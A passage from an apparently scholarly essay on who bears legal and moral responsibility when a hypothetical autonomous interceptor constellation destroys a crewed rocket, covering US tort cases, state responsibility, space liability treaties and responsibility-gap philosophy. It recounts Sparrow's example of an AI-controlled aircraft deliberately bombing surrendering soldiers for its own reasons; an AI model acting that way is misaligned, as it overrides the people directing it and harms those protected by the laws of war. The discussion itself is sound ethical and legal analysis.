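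If courts keep the present test, the maker of a fixed rule with a deadly gap could have a stronger defence than the maker of a trained model that would usually have spared the crew. This gives companies a reason to prefer systems that officials can inspect, but it could also reward a contractor for persuading the government to approve a detailed and dangerous specification.

### Suing the armed force

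Relatives of some of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that helped build Aegis. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ended the claims against both the government and the companies in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces in "time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court thought an organised series of significant clashes between American and Iranian forces was enough. It gave three reasons for the exception. Soldiers should not have to worry about lawsuits in battle. War harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for trying to save their own lives. The exception applied whether or not the crew had been careful,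 and whether the missiles were "smart" or dumb.

These reasons are weaker for the interceptors. Nobody in the armed force was in danger when the constellation fired, and the rocket's crew might be the only victims. If the accident happened before any fighting, the combat exception would probably not apply.

The families could still lose. The Act excludes claims over discretionary decisions, and approving the specification was probably one, though forgetting to enter a flight notice was not. The Act also excludes claims arising in a foreign country, and the Supreme Court has held that this depends on where the injury happened, not where officials made their mistake. A court would have to decide whether a rocket climbing towards space was still in a foreign country. Some judges would refuse to hear such a case at all. In *Nejad v. United States*, an earlier suit over Flight 655, the court declined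 to examine how the Navy had carried out the president's orders. The majority in *Koohi*, however, thought judges could decide claims for damages even when they concerned combat.

*Koohi* also protected the companies that built Aegis, on the grounds that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people targeted by authorised military force. The court did not ask whether the Navy or the companies had chosen the design. That question matters more since *Hencely*, which allows protection for combat activities only where the conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that *Hencely* displaced rulings by other appeals courts, including those in Washington, D.C., and Philadelphia. The report does not mention *Koohi*, so its protection for weapon makers may survive in part.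 The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense* suggests that contractors will now argue that the government tacitly approved what they did.

Three justices dissented in *Hencely*, partly because contractors would defend themselves by blaming commanders, and courts would then have to judge the commanders' decisions. They also noted that under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the Army shared the blame, because nobody can make the Army pay. An interceptor contractor could be in the same position if it lost the *Boyle* defence. That would be hard on the company, but the trial might be the families' best chance of learning who knew about the gap in the table.

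Foreign victims sometimes win lawsuits against contractors. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI* reports that an appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI in 2026. That case concerned the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, so it is little evidence of how courts would treat the makers of defective weapons.

Task & Purpose's *Military contractors no longer have 'immunity' to lawsuits brought by troops* explains that the Feres doctrine, from a 1950 Supreme Court decision, also bars American service members from suing the federal government over injuries on active duty. The doctrine covers deaths too, so it would have blocked a negligence claim by the family of Nathan White, the Navy pilot whom a Patriot battery shot down. *Hencely* leaves the doctrine in place but makes it easier to sue contractors. The *Boyle* Court had refused to base the contractors'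 defence on Feres, because that would have protected contractors from soldiers' claims even over ordinary goods, but not from civilians' claims over government designs.

### Payment without an admission

Governments sometimes pay people who could not win in court. Iran brought a case over Flight 655 to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the United States told the court that it had announced immediately after the shootdown that it intended to compensate the victims' families. The two governments settled in 1996. Without accepting legal liability, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who had died, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others.

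Such payments can reach families whom the courts would turn away, and a government may pay sooner if it does not have to admit a violation. But the government largely controls the amount and timing, and it can pay without explaining what went wrong. In the interceptor case, a payment might let the armed force keep its specification unchanged.

### When the machine's act is the state's act

A state that is immune in its own courts still has duties to other states. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts treat much of the text as existing law, although it is not a treaty. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

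Attribution is easy in the interceptor case. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, is the conduct of the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that this rule still applies to autonomous systems, because it doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine performed the act. Lawyers who write about autonomous weapons often apply Article 8 instead, which covers private groups acting under a state's direction or control. Nayak, Malik and colleagues consider this a mistake when a state's own forces are involved. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control so strictly that a state can finance and equip a group, and even choose its targets, without becoming responsible for a particular attack.

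Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state at war responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Because an interceptor is not a person, the state's responsibility under this rule rests on the act of the commander who activated it. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but is bound by a similar rule in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare.

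The Lieber Institute article disagrees, arguing that an act is hard to attribute to a state when a system behaves unpredictably and nobody directed the specific action. This objection is weak because Article 4 does not require anyone to predict or direct the specific act. It also has little bearing on the interceptors, which behaved predictably.

It is harder to determine whether the state breached an obligation. If there was a war, the state could argue that it made an honest mistake and did not attack civilians on purpose. The other government would have a stronger argument based on the duty to take precautions, since the armed force had the flight notice and failed to use it. If there was no war, the state used force against a foreign rocket without being under attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake excuses that, but losing the notice makes the mistake look less reasonable.

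Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty rule under which a state would be responsible for harm that an autonomous cyber weapon causes within the limits of its authorisation, even if no person chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility only by showing that the weapon had scored well enough on their test of human control and had acted outside its programmed limits. Under a similar rule for interceptors, the state would be responsible in the hypothetical case, because the constellation stayed within its limits. But the rule would also excuse the state for some malfunctions, and it is hard to see why the victims of a malfunctioning weapon should have a weaker claim than the victims of one that stayed within its limits.

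Other states have few ways to make a responsible state repair the harm. They can protest, negotiate or take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a trade concession. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. In its case against the United States, Iran relied on aviation treaties that both countries had joined, and the 1996 settlement ended the case before any judgment on the merits. Foreign courts usually grant a state immunity for its military acts, and secrecy can keep claimants from the evidence, according to the Lieber Institute article. Nayak and colleagues reviewed eleven cyber operations attributed to states and found almost no compensation or legal consequences.

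### The space treaties

Space law makes some of this easier. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage an object causes to another member state or its people if it launched the object, paid for the launch, or if the launch took place from its territory.

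Under the 1972 Liability Convention, that liability is absolute for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, so the claimant state has to prove only the damage and its cause. For damage elsewhere to another state's space object, or to people aboard it, the claimant must also prove fault.

| Harm after the interceptor hits the rocket | Standard |
|---|---|
| Deaths of the rocket's crew | Fault |
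| Wreckage kills a farmer in another country | Absolute |
| Wreckage strikes a foreign airliner | Absolute |
| Debris damages a foreign satellite | Fault |
| Wreckage kills a citizen of the state that owns the interceptors | National law; the Convention does not apply |

So the farmer's government would have an easier claim than the government of the astronauts the interceptor was aimed at. The Convention treats the two claims differently because people on the ground have not chosen to take part in spaceflight. This distinction makes less sense for a weapon, since astronauts accept the risks of a launch but not the risk that another state will shoot them down.

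The Convention does not define fault, and no tribunal has applied the standard. After an American communications satellite and a disused Russian one collided in 2009, neither government brought a claim. In the interceptor case, there was probably fault in the ordinary sense of the word, although the state would point out that every component had met its specification. The Convention refers to the fault of persons for whom the state is responsible, and people had lost the notice and approved a rule that treated its absence as hostile. It is less clear whether a treaty written with accidents in mind covers a deliberate shot, particularly in wartime, though its text has no exception for weapons.

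The only formal claim under the Convention so far concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor. In January 1978 it came down where nobody had intended, breaking up over northern Canada and scattering radioactive debris. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million of it. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Even with absolute liability, the settlement took three years and covered about a fifth of the cost.

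If a year of diplomacy does not settle the claim, either state can demand a claims commission, but the commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound. The astronauts' families cannot use this procedure themselves and would need a government willing to bring the claim. During a crisis, that government might prefer to trade the claim for something else.

### Interceptors as a commercial service

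A state might also buy missile defence from a company that owns the satellites. CSIS's *The Golden Dome as a Service* considers an arrangement in which a company detects and tracks missiles and supplies the interceptors, while a government employee decides whether to fire. American law reserves "inherently governmental" functions, such as directing military action, for government employees. CSIS sees no clear legal barrier to buying the rest of the service, though it expects resistance from military culture and procurement practice.

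The paper argues that such weapons would not be used against human beings, and it treats danger to astronauts as an indirect effect of debris. But a weapon could also endanger astronauts directly, by mistaking a crewed rocket for a missile. The requirement for a government employee is also a weaker safeguard than it seems in the boost phase, when that person may have time only to accept the company's warning.

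A service contract would change who pays damages in an American court. CSIS favours services because the government buys an outcome without setting detailed specifications, which leaves companies free to innovate. But a company that chose its own way of recognising a missile would have trouble showing that the government had approved that choice, as *Boyle* requires. It might raise its price to cover the risk, or ask the government to promise to pay any damages. Under the White House's ban on unapproved vendor shut-offs, the company could also be liable for satellites that it owned but could not switch off on its own.

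The change would matter much less between states. If an official decided to fire, the act would be the state's under Article 4. If the company's software fired by itself, lawyers might argue about who controlled it, but the Outer Space Treaty would still make the state responsible for its company's activities in space. CSIS suggests a company could sell the same service to allied governments. An ally that ordered a mistaken shot could then share responsibility, but the state that launched the interceptor would remain liable under the space treaties.

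### Paying without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof's "war torts" proposal would apply something like absolute liability to war. In 2016 she argued that states should pay for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she proposed a broader scheme that would cover any kind of weapon and include civilians harmed by lawful attacks. Under either version, families would not have to identify the person who should have prevented the harm.

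The proposal suits accidents like the interceptor case, where many people contributed and each can produce a document in their defence. The state chose to use the weapon and benefits from it, and it can spread the cost among its taxpayers. Governments have accepted absolute liability for a dangerous technology before, in the Liability Convention. But both versions of the proposal concern armed conflict, so neither would apply if the rocket was destroyed in peacetime.

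*Koohi* contains two objections to such a scheme, that commanders might hesitate in battle and that compensating a few of war's many victims is arbitrary. The first has little force if the treasury pays instead of the commander. The second applies to the 2016 version, which would pay a family whose relative was killed by an autonomous weapon but not one whose relative was killed by a gunner making the same mistake. Governments would then have a reason to claim that an operator had been in control. The 2022 version avoids this, but it would cost far more, and governments that fight often would have little reason to join.

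Paying compensation might not make the weapons safer either. At the invented rates used earlier, the constellation would wrongly destroy an average of 0.6 civilian rockets over 20 years. If the state paid $10 million for each of four people aboard and $100 million for the rocket, the expected bill would be 0.6 × $140 million, or $84 million. Giving operators 30 seconds to decide would cost at least an estimated $800 million in extra interceptors. A government that considered only the money would keep the faster system and pay compensation.

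Even so, compensation is worthwhile in itself, and larger payments or the publicity around them might influence a government more than this calculation suggests. But a no-fault scheme would remove one reason to find out why the notice was missing. Governments could correct that by requiring the paying state to investigate each accident and publish its findings.

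## Whether moral responsibility can go missing

A government can compensate the crew's families even if nobody deserves blame for the deaths. Philosophers who warn of a responsibility gap, in which somebody ought to be to blame but nobody can fairly be blamed, are mostly thinking of machines that surprise their makers. But the interceptors did what anyone who had read the specification would have predicted.

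### The argument from machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) sets out the argument for machines in general. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could use them to choose between alternatives. For ordinary machines, this supports holding whoever puts the machine into operation responsible while it works as specified, and the manufacturer responsible when it doesn't. The manufacturer transfers control to the user by describing in the manual how the machine will behave. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

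This rule fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors beforehand, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over these machines to be responsible for everything they do, and that giving them up is not realistic.

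Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended the argument to war. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else, and it has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers** are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.
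- **The commander** accepted a risk by sending the weapon. If the weapon is merely unpredictable, it resembles artillery that sometimes misses, and the commander answers for the deaths. If it really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders did not determine what it did, and punishing the commander would be unfair.
- **The machine** cannot be responsible unless people can punish it, and punishment requires that it can suffer in a way they would take seriously.

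Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that armed forces should not use autonomous weapons if nobody can be responsible for the deaths they cause.

### When the weapon did as it was told

Neither argument establishes a responsibility gap in the interceptor case. The constellation worked as specified, so under Matthias's rule responsibility falls on the commander and the armed force who put it into operation, not on the operator at the console, who only watched. Sparrow's objection to blaming the commander also fails, because the interceptors had no aims of their own. They picked out individual rockets, but their instructions fully determined what they did, so the people who set their objective cannot shift the blame to the machines.

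In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Himmelreich defines a commander as controlling an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it hits one particular vehicle, because in a similar situation it might have hit another. But the commander does control whether anything in the region is at risk of being hit. Himmelreich thinks control over this risk is enough to meet the requirement that responsibility involves control.

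The interceptors' commander had more control than that, because the result depends more closely on the order when a weapon is reliable. Once the notice was missing and the rocket was due to fly, the crew would live if the constellation stayed off, but activating it would kill them unless the operator intervened.

But Matthias holds that responsibility also requires knowledge, a condition Himmelreich sets aside. When a weapon does exactly what its specification requires, the difficulty in assigning blame therefore concerns knowledge rather than control. A commander who did not know about the launch is to blame only if they should have found out.

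The original argument regains some force for AI agents that interpret their orders, since nobody can predict exactly what they will do. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are not fully responsible for them. *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) uses the same comparison to argue that the people in charge are responsible. Nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings by children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a dangerous task to a person or machine that is only almost competent is negligent. This is a good answer when the people in charge knew, or should have known, that the machine was not competent, but it is weaker when long and honest testing had given them good reason to think it was.

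### An error between the tasks

The best case for a gap in the interceptor accident comes from the way the armed force divided its work. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that no single one seems answerable for it. Suppose that no procedure made entering flight notices anyone's job. The argument then goes like this:

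1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could reasonably have foreseen it and had a duty to help prevent it.
2. Foreseeing the crew's deaths took two pieces of knowledge: that the weapon attacks unlisted rockets, and that a crewed rocket was about to fly unlisted.
3. The programme's staff had the first piece. The office that received the flight notice had most of the second. Nobody had both.
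4. Nobody had the job of putting them together.
5. So nobody is to blame.

On Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists when something that can act, but cannot itself be responsible, does a thing for which nobody is responsible, although a human who had done the same thing would be. The interceptor fails the last condition, because a human gunner with the same incomplete table would probably have fired too, and few people would blame the gunner. The armed force as a whole comes much closer to meeting the definition. Its members together had both pieces of knowledge, and a single person who had both and still fired would plainly be to blame. Any gap would therefore result from how the force was organised, and the same accident could happen with a missile that a person fires.

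Small lapses are hard to blame on individuals because their combined effect can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose five people each have a 30% chance of noticing the gap in the table if they are careful, and a 10% chance if they assume somebody else is checking. If all five are careful, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five assume somebody else is checking, it falls by 42 percentage points, to 41%. If only one does, it falls by just 4.8 points. Five such lapses, measured separately, add up to 24 points, and the other 18 arise only because the lapses occurred together.

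Knowing that colleagues aren't checking carefully is a reason to check, though people often use it as an excuse for not checking. On the same numbers, someone who knows that four colleagues are slack can raise the chance of catching the error from 41% to 54% by being careful.

The argument for a gap has two weak steps. Step 2 requires too much foresight. Anyone who has worked in an office can foresee that a form will eventually go missing. If a weapon treats a missing form as a sign of attack, the danger is obvious to anyone who considers both facts, even if they can't foresee the particular crew or launch. Step 4 treats a failing as an excuse. Somebody decided how to divide the work, and leaders who field a weapon that depends on a table have a duty to assign someone to maintain it.

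The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to ascribe responsibility when something goes wrong. But difficulty in finding the responsible person does not show that no one is responsible. An inquiry into the interceptors might take months to find out who divided up the duties, and could then reasonably criticise that person.

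A real gap in responsibility is still possible. Suppose the leaders had given the job to a competent office, the office had checked the table that morning, and the company had then moved its launch forward by an hour and sent a correction that a storm delayed. Perhaps nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Sparrow allows for such accidents and objects only to ways of fighting in which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. An organisation could fail that test, just as a weapon could. If an armed force divides its work so finely that every inquiry ends with nobody to blame, then by Sparrow's reasoning it has grounds to reorganise before it uses even a simple weapon.

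### Answering for a risk

Several kinds of responsibility can be missing when a system causes harm. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a 2020 European Commission report that distinguishes five gaps. There may be nobody to give a public account of the harm, nobody to blame, nobody to pay compensation, nobody with a duty to prevent the harm, or nobody disposed to take responsibility. In the interceptor case, the first gap was that nobody had a duty to prevent the harm. If somebody had been in charge of the table, the rocket might have survived, and if it had not, investigators would have known where to begin.

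Himmelreich's reply to the gap argument mostly concerns who must give an account. In one example, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing the risk, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but is not necessarily to blame. Blame depends on the evidence available and on whether the commander took the risk carelessly. US Army policy similarly makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do".

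By this standard, the interceptors' commander clearly has to answer to the families. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on how easy it would have been to ask what else was flying that day. The commander had hours to spare and a telephone on the desk, so it was easy. If an attack had seemed minutes away, the failure to ask would be much easier to forgive.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war. They think a person of high enough standing could volunteer by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who had signed for the constellation could not call it unfair when the families demanded an explanation or a resignation. The general would also have a strong reason to ask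 about missing notices before signing.

Signing a document that accepts responsibility for a system cannot make a general guilty of the harm it causes, just as a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's theft does not become a thief. If the general had asked every sensible question and the accident still happened, the general would owe the families an explanation and perhaps have to resign, but would not have acted badly. A general who signed without asking anything would be to blame for that carelessness. Armed forces could also misuse the arrangement by finding one volunteer to accept responsibility and excusing everyone else.

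### Responsibility held jointly

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already offers a way to distribute responsibility. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, gives a more detailed account, in which people act jointly when each does their part to achieve a shared end and relies on the others to achieve it. If a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires, they have killed the man together. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for his death. All the responsibility belongs to individuals, so the account doesn't need to assume a group mind.

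This works well for a drone crew, whose members know what the others are doing and why. It is harder to apply to the interceptors. The programmer, the commander and the staff who received the notice all aimed to stop missiles, but they may never have heard of each other, and none of them aimed to destroy a crewed rocket. It applies more easily to the people who jointly decided to field and activate the constellation. Miller discusses a very similar weapon, which faces a single attacker and has an override, but leaves the operator no time to make an informed judgement about using it. Miller holds the commanders who jointly decided to deploy the weapon responsible for the result.

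Miller also suggests two remedies. Institutions can redesign jobs to assign duties that nobody had before, which would close the gap in the flight notices in future. A law could also make a whole unit criminally liable for a terrible outcome to which many members made very small contributions, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates. This second remedy would give colleagues a reason to check each other's work, but it might also punish people whose only fault was belonging to a badly run unit, and it could discourage members from reporting near misses.

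### Deaths for which nobody need be blamed

Some philosophers think a gap in responsibility can be acceptable. Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a bridge. Engineers build it to carry certain loads and survive certain weather, officials inspect it, and drivers obey the weight limit. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because making it strong enough would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. The required degree of reliability is the bridge's tolerance level. Nobody is to blame for deaths caused by conditions beyond that level, though somebody may still owe compensation.

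The same can hold for a weapon, on two conditions. It must expose civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible. Simpson and Müller support the first condition with an example from James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. This second policy leaves only 11 expected deaths but seems wrong, because it endangers some people for the benefit of others.

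The interceptors resemble the second policy. Foreign astronauts faced no danger from boost-phase weapons until the constellation existed, and most of the benefit goes to people in the country it defends. A specification that allows one mistake in 10,000 launches therefore doesn't excuse the deaths, even if the constellation saves far more lives than it takes. The specification also fails the second condition, since a daily call to the launch companies would have reduced the risk for almost nothing. Under Simpson and Müller's scheme, the blame then falls on the public authorities. Engineers who meet the legal standard, and have no reason to know that it is too lax, are not to blame for it.

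Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps. Many choices are tragic, meaning that every option leaves a real obligation unmet. Doctors who had too few ventilators early in the Covid-19 pandemic faced such choices. Making them can be a heavy burden, and one advantage of machines may be that people can delegate tragic choices without burdening somebody else. Danaher claims only that delegating them is sometimes worthwhile.

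An operator deciding whether to shoot down what could be either a missile headed for a city or a rocket carrying a crew may face a tragic choice, and it might be humane to spare them from making it in ten seconds. But somebody still has to set the system's threshold for firing, so much of the burden moves to that earlier decision. Mislaying a flight notice, as the armed force did, involved no such choice, so tolerating gaps in responsibility for tragic choices would be a poor excuse for that mistake.

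Talking too readily about responsibility gaps is also dangerous in practice. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use these systems as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgement. An officer who expects the public to accept that nobody was to blame has less reason to ask questions before activating a weapon.

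### Whom people blame

Psychologists have tested how the public assigns blame to people and machines. "AI in the Sky", a 2019 paper by Bertram Malle and colleagues, described a choice between striking a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and calling off the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. A human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone made the decision. About 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and 51% about the drone. Those respondents held machines and humans to the same standard, with more than 80% saying the strike should go ahead, but blamed them differently. The researchers suspected this was because people saw the pilot, unlike the machines, as part of a chain of command.

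In a study published in 2024, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's example. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system itself responsible, and partly excused the humans who worked with it.

Both studies surveyed members of the public, so soldiers might answer differently. The machines in the studies also made their own choices, so the results don't show how people would judge a weapon that correctly followed a bad specification.

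Such research can help predict how a jury or an angry public will react, and whether they will blame an operator who had little control, as in a moral crumple zone. It can also show that a machine draws blame away from the people who deployed it, which is the result Filler fears. But it cannot settle who is responsible. A drone cannot explain itself to a family or resolve to do better, however many respondents blame it. Still, if almost everyone finds a theory of blame unfair, that is a reason to re-examine it.

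### Dividing the responsibility

A fair division of responsibility depends on what each party knew, what each could have changed, and what each had agreed to answer for. The last matters because people accept some duties along with their jobs. *Meaningful Human Command* cites Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and an officer who accepts the authority can hardly refuse the other two. The table assumes that nobody had the job of entering flight notices and nobody had given a warning.

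| Party | Knew | Could change | Had agreed to answer for | Fair judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The rule for unlisted rockets | The code, within the specification | Correct code | Little or no blame |
| Contractor | How the table worked | Could propose a safeguard | A product that met the contract | Some blame, for not asking who kept the table up to date |
| Programme manager | That a missing notice made a rocket a target | The specification | A system fit for use | Serious blame |
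| Approving official | The specification and test results | Could refuse or set conditions | Acceptable risk to bystanders | Serious blame |
| Commander | The rule in outline, but not the launch | The region, the hours and the checks beforehand | The command's actions | Must answer for the deaths; some blame for not asking what else was flying |
| Operator | What the display showed | Very little in the time | Following procedure | No blame |
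| Leaders of the operating organisation | That the weapon relied on flight notices | Who did which job | Running the system safely | The most blame |
| State | What its officials knew | Whether to keep the constellation | Its forces' conduct | Must explain, apologise and pay |

The leaders are most to blame because only they could have combined the two halves of the knowledge, and they could have done so with almost no effort at any time over several years. The operator is least to blame because a person with a few seconds and a misleading screen has no fair chance to act better.

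Reasonable people could divide the blame differently. Those who care most about control will put more of it on the commander, whose order decided whether people lived or died that day. Those who care most about foresight will put more of it on the programme manager. But if the specification was sound when only missiles flew from the region, that blame belongs to whoever was in charge when the launch pad opened. Philosophers also disagree about whether an armed force can itself be to blame, separately from its leaders. If it can, it might deserve blame even after all of them had retired.

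Suppose, finally, that entering the notice was a clerk's job and the clerk forgot. The clerk has done something wrong, but thousands of clerks make the same slip on days when it harms nobody. Some people think the deaths make this clerk more blameworthy than the rest. Others think all the clerks are equally careless and this one was only unlucky. On the second view, nearly all the blame for the deaths stays with the people who let a crew's survival depend on a clerk remembering to enter a notice.
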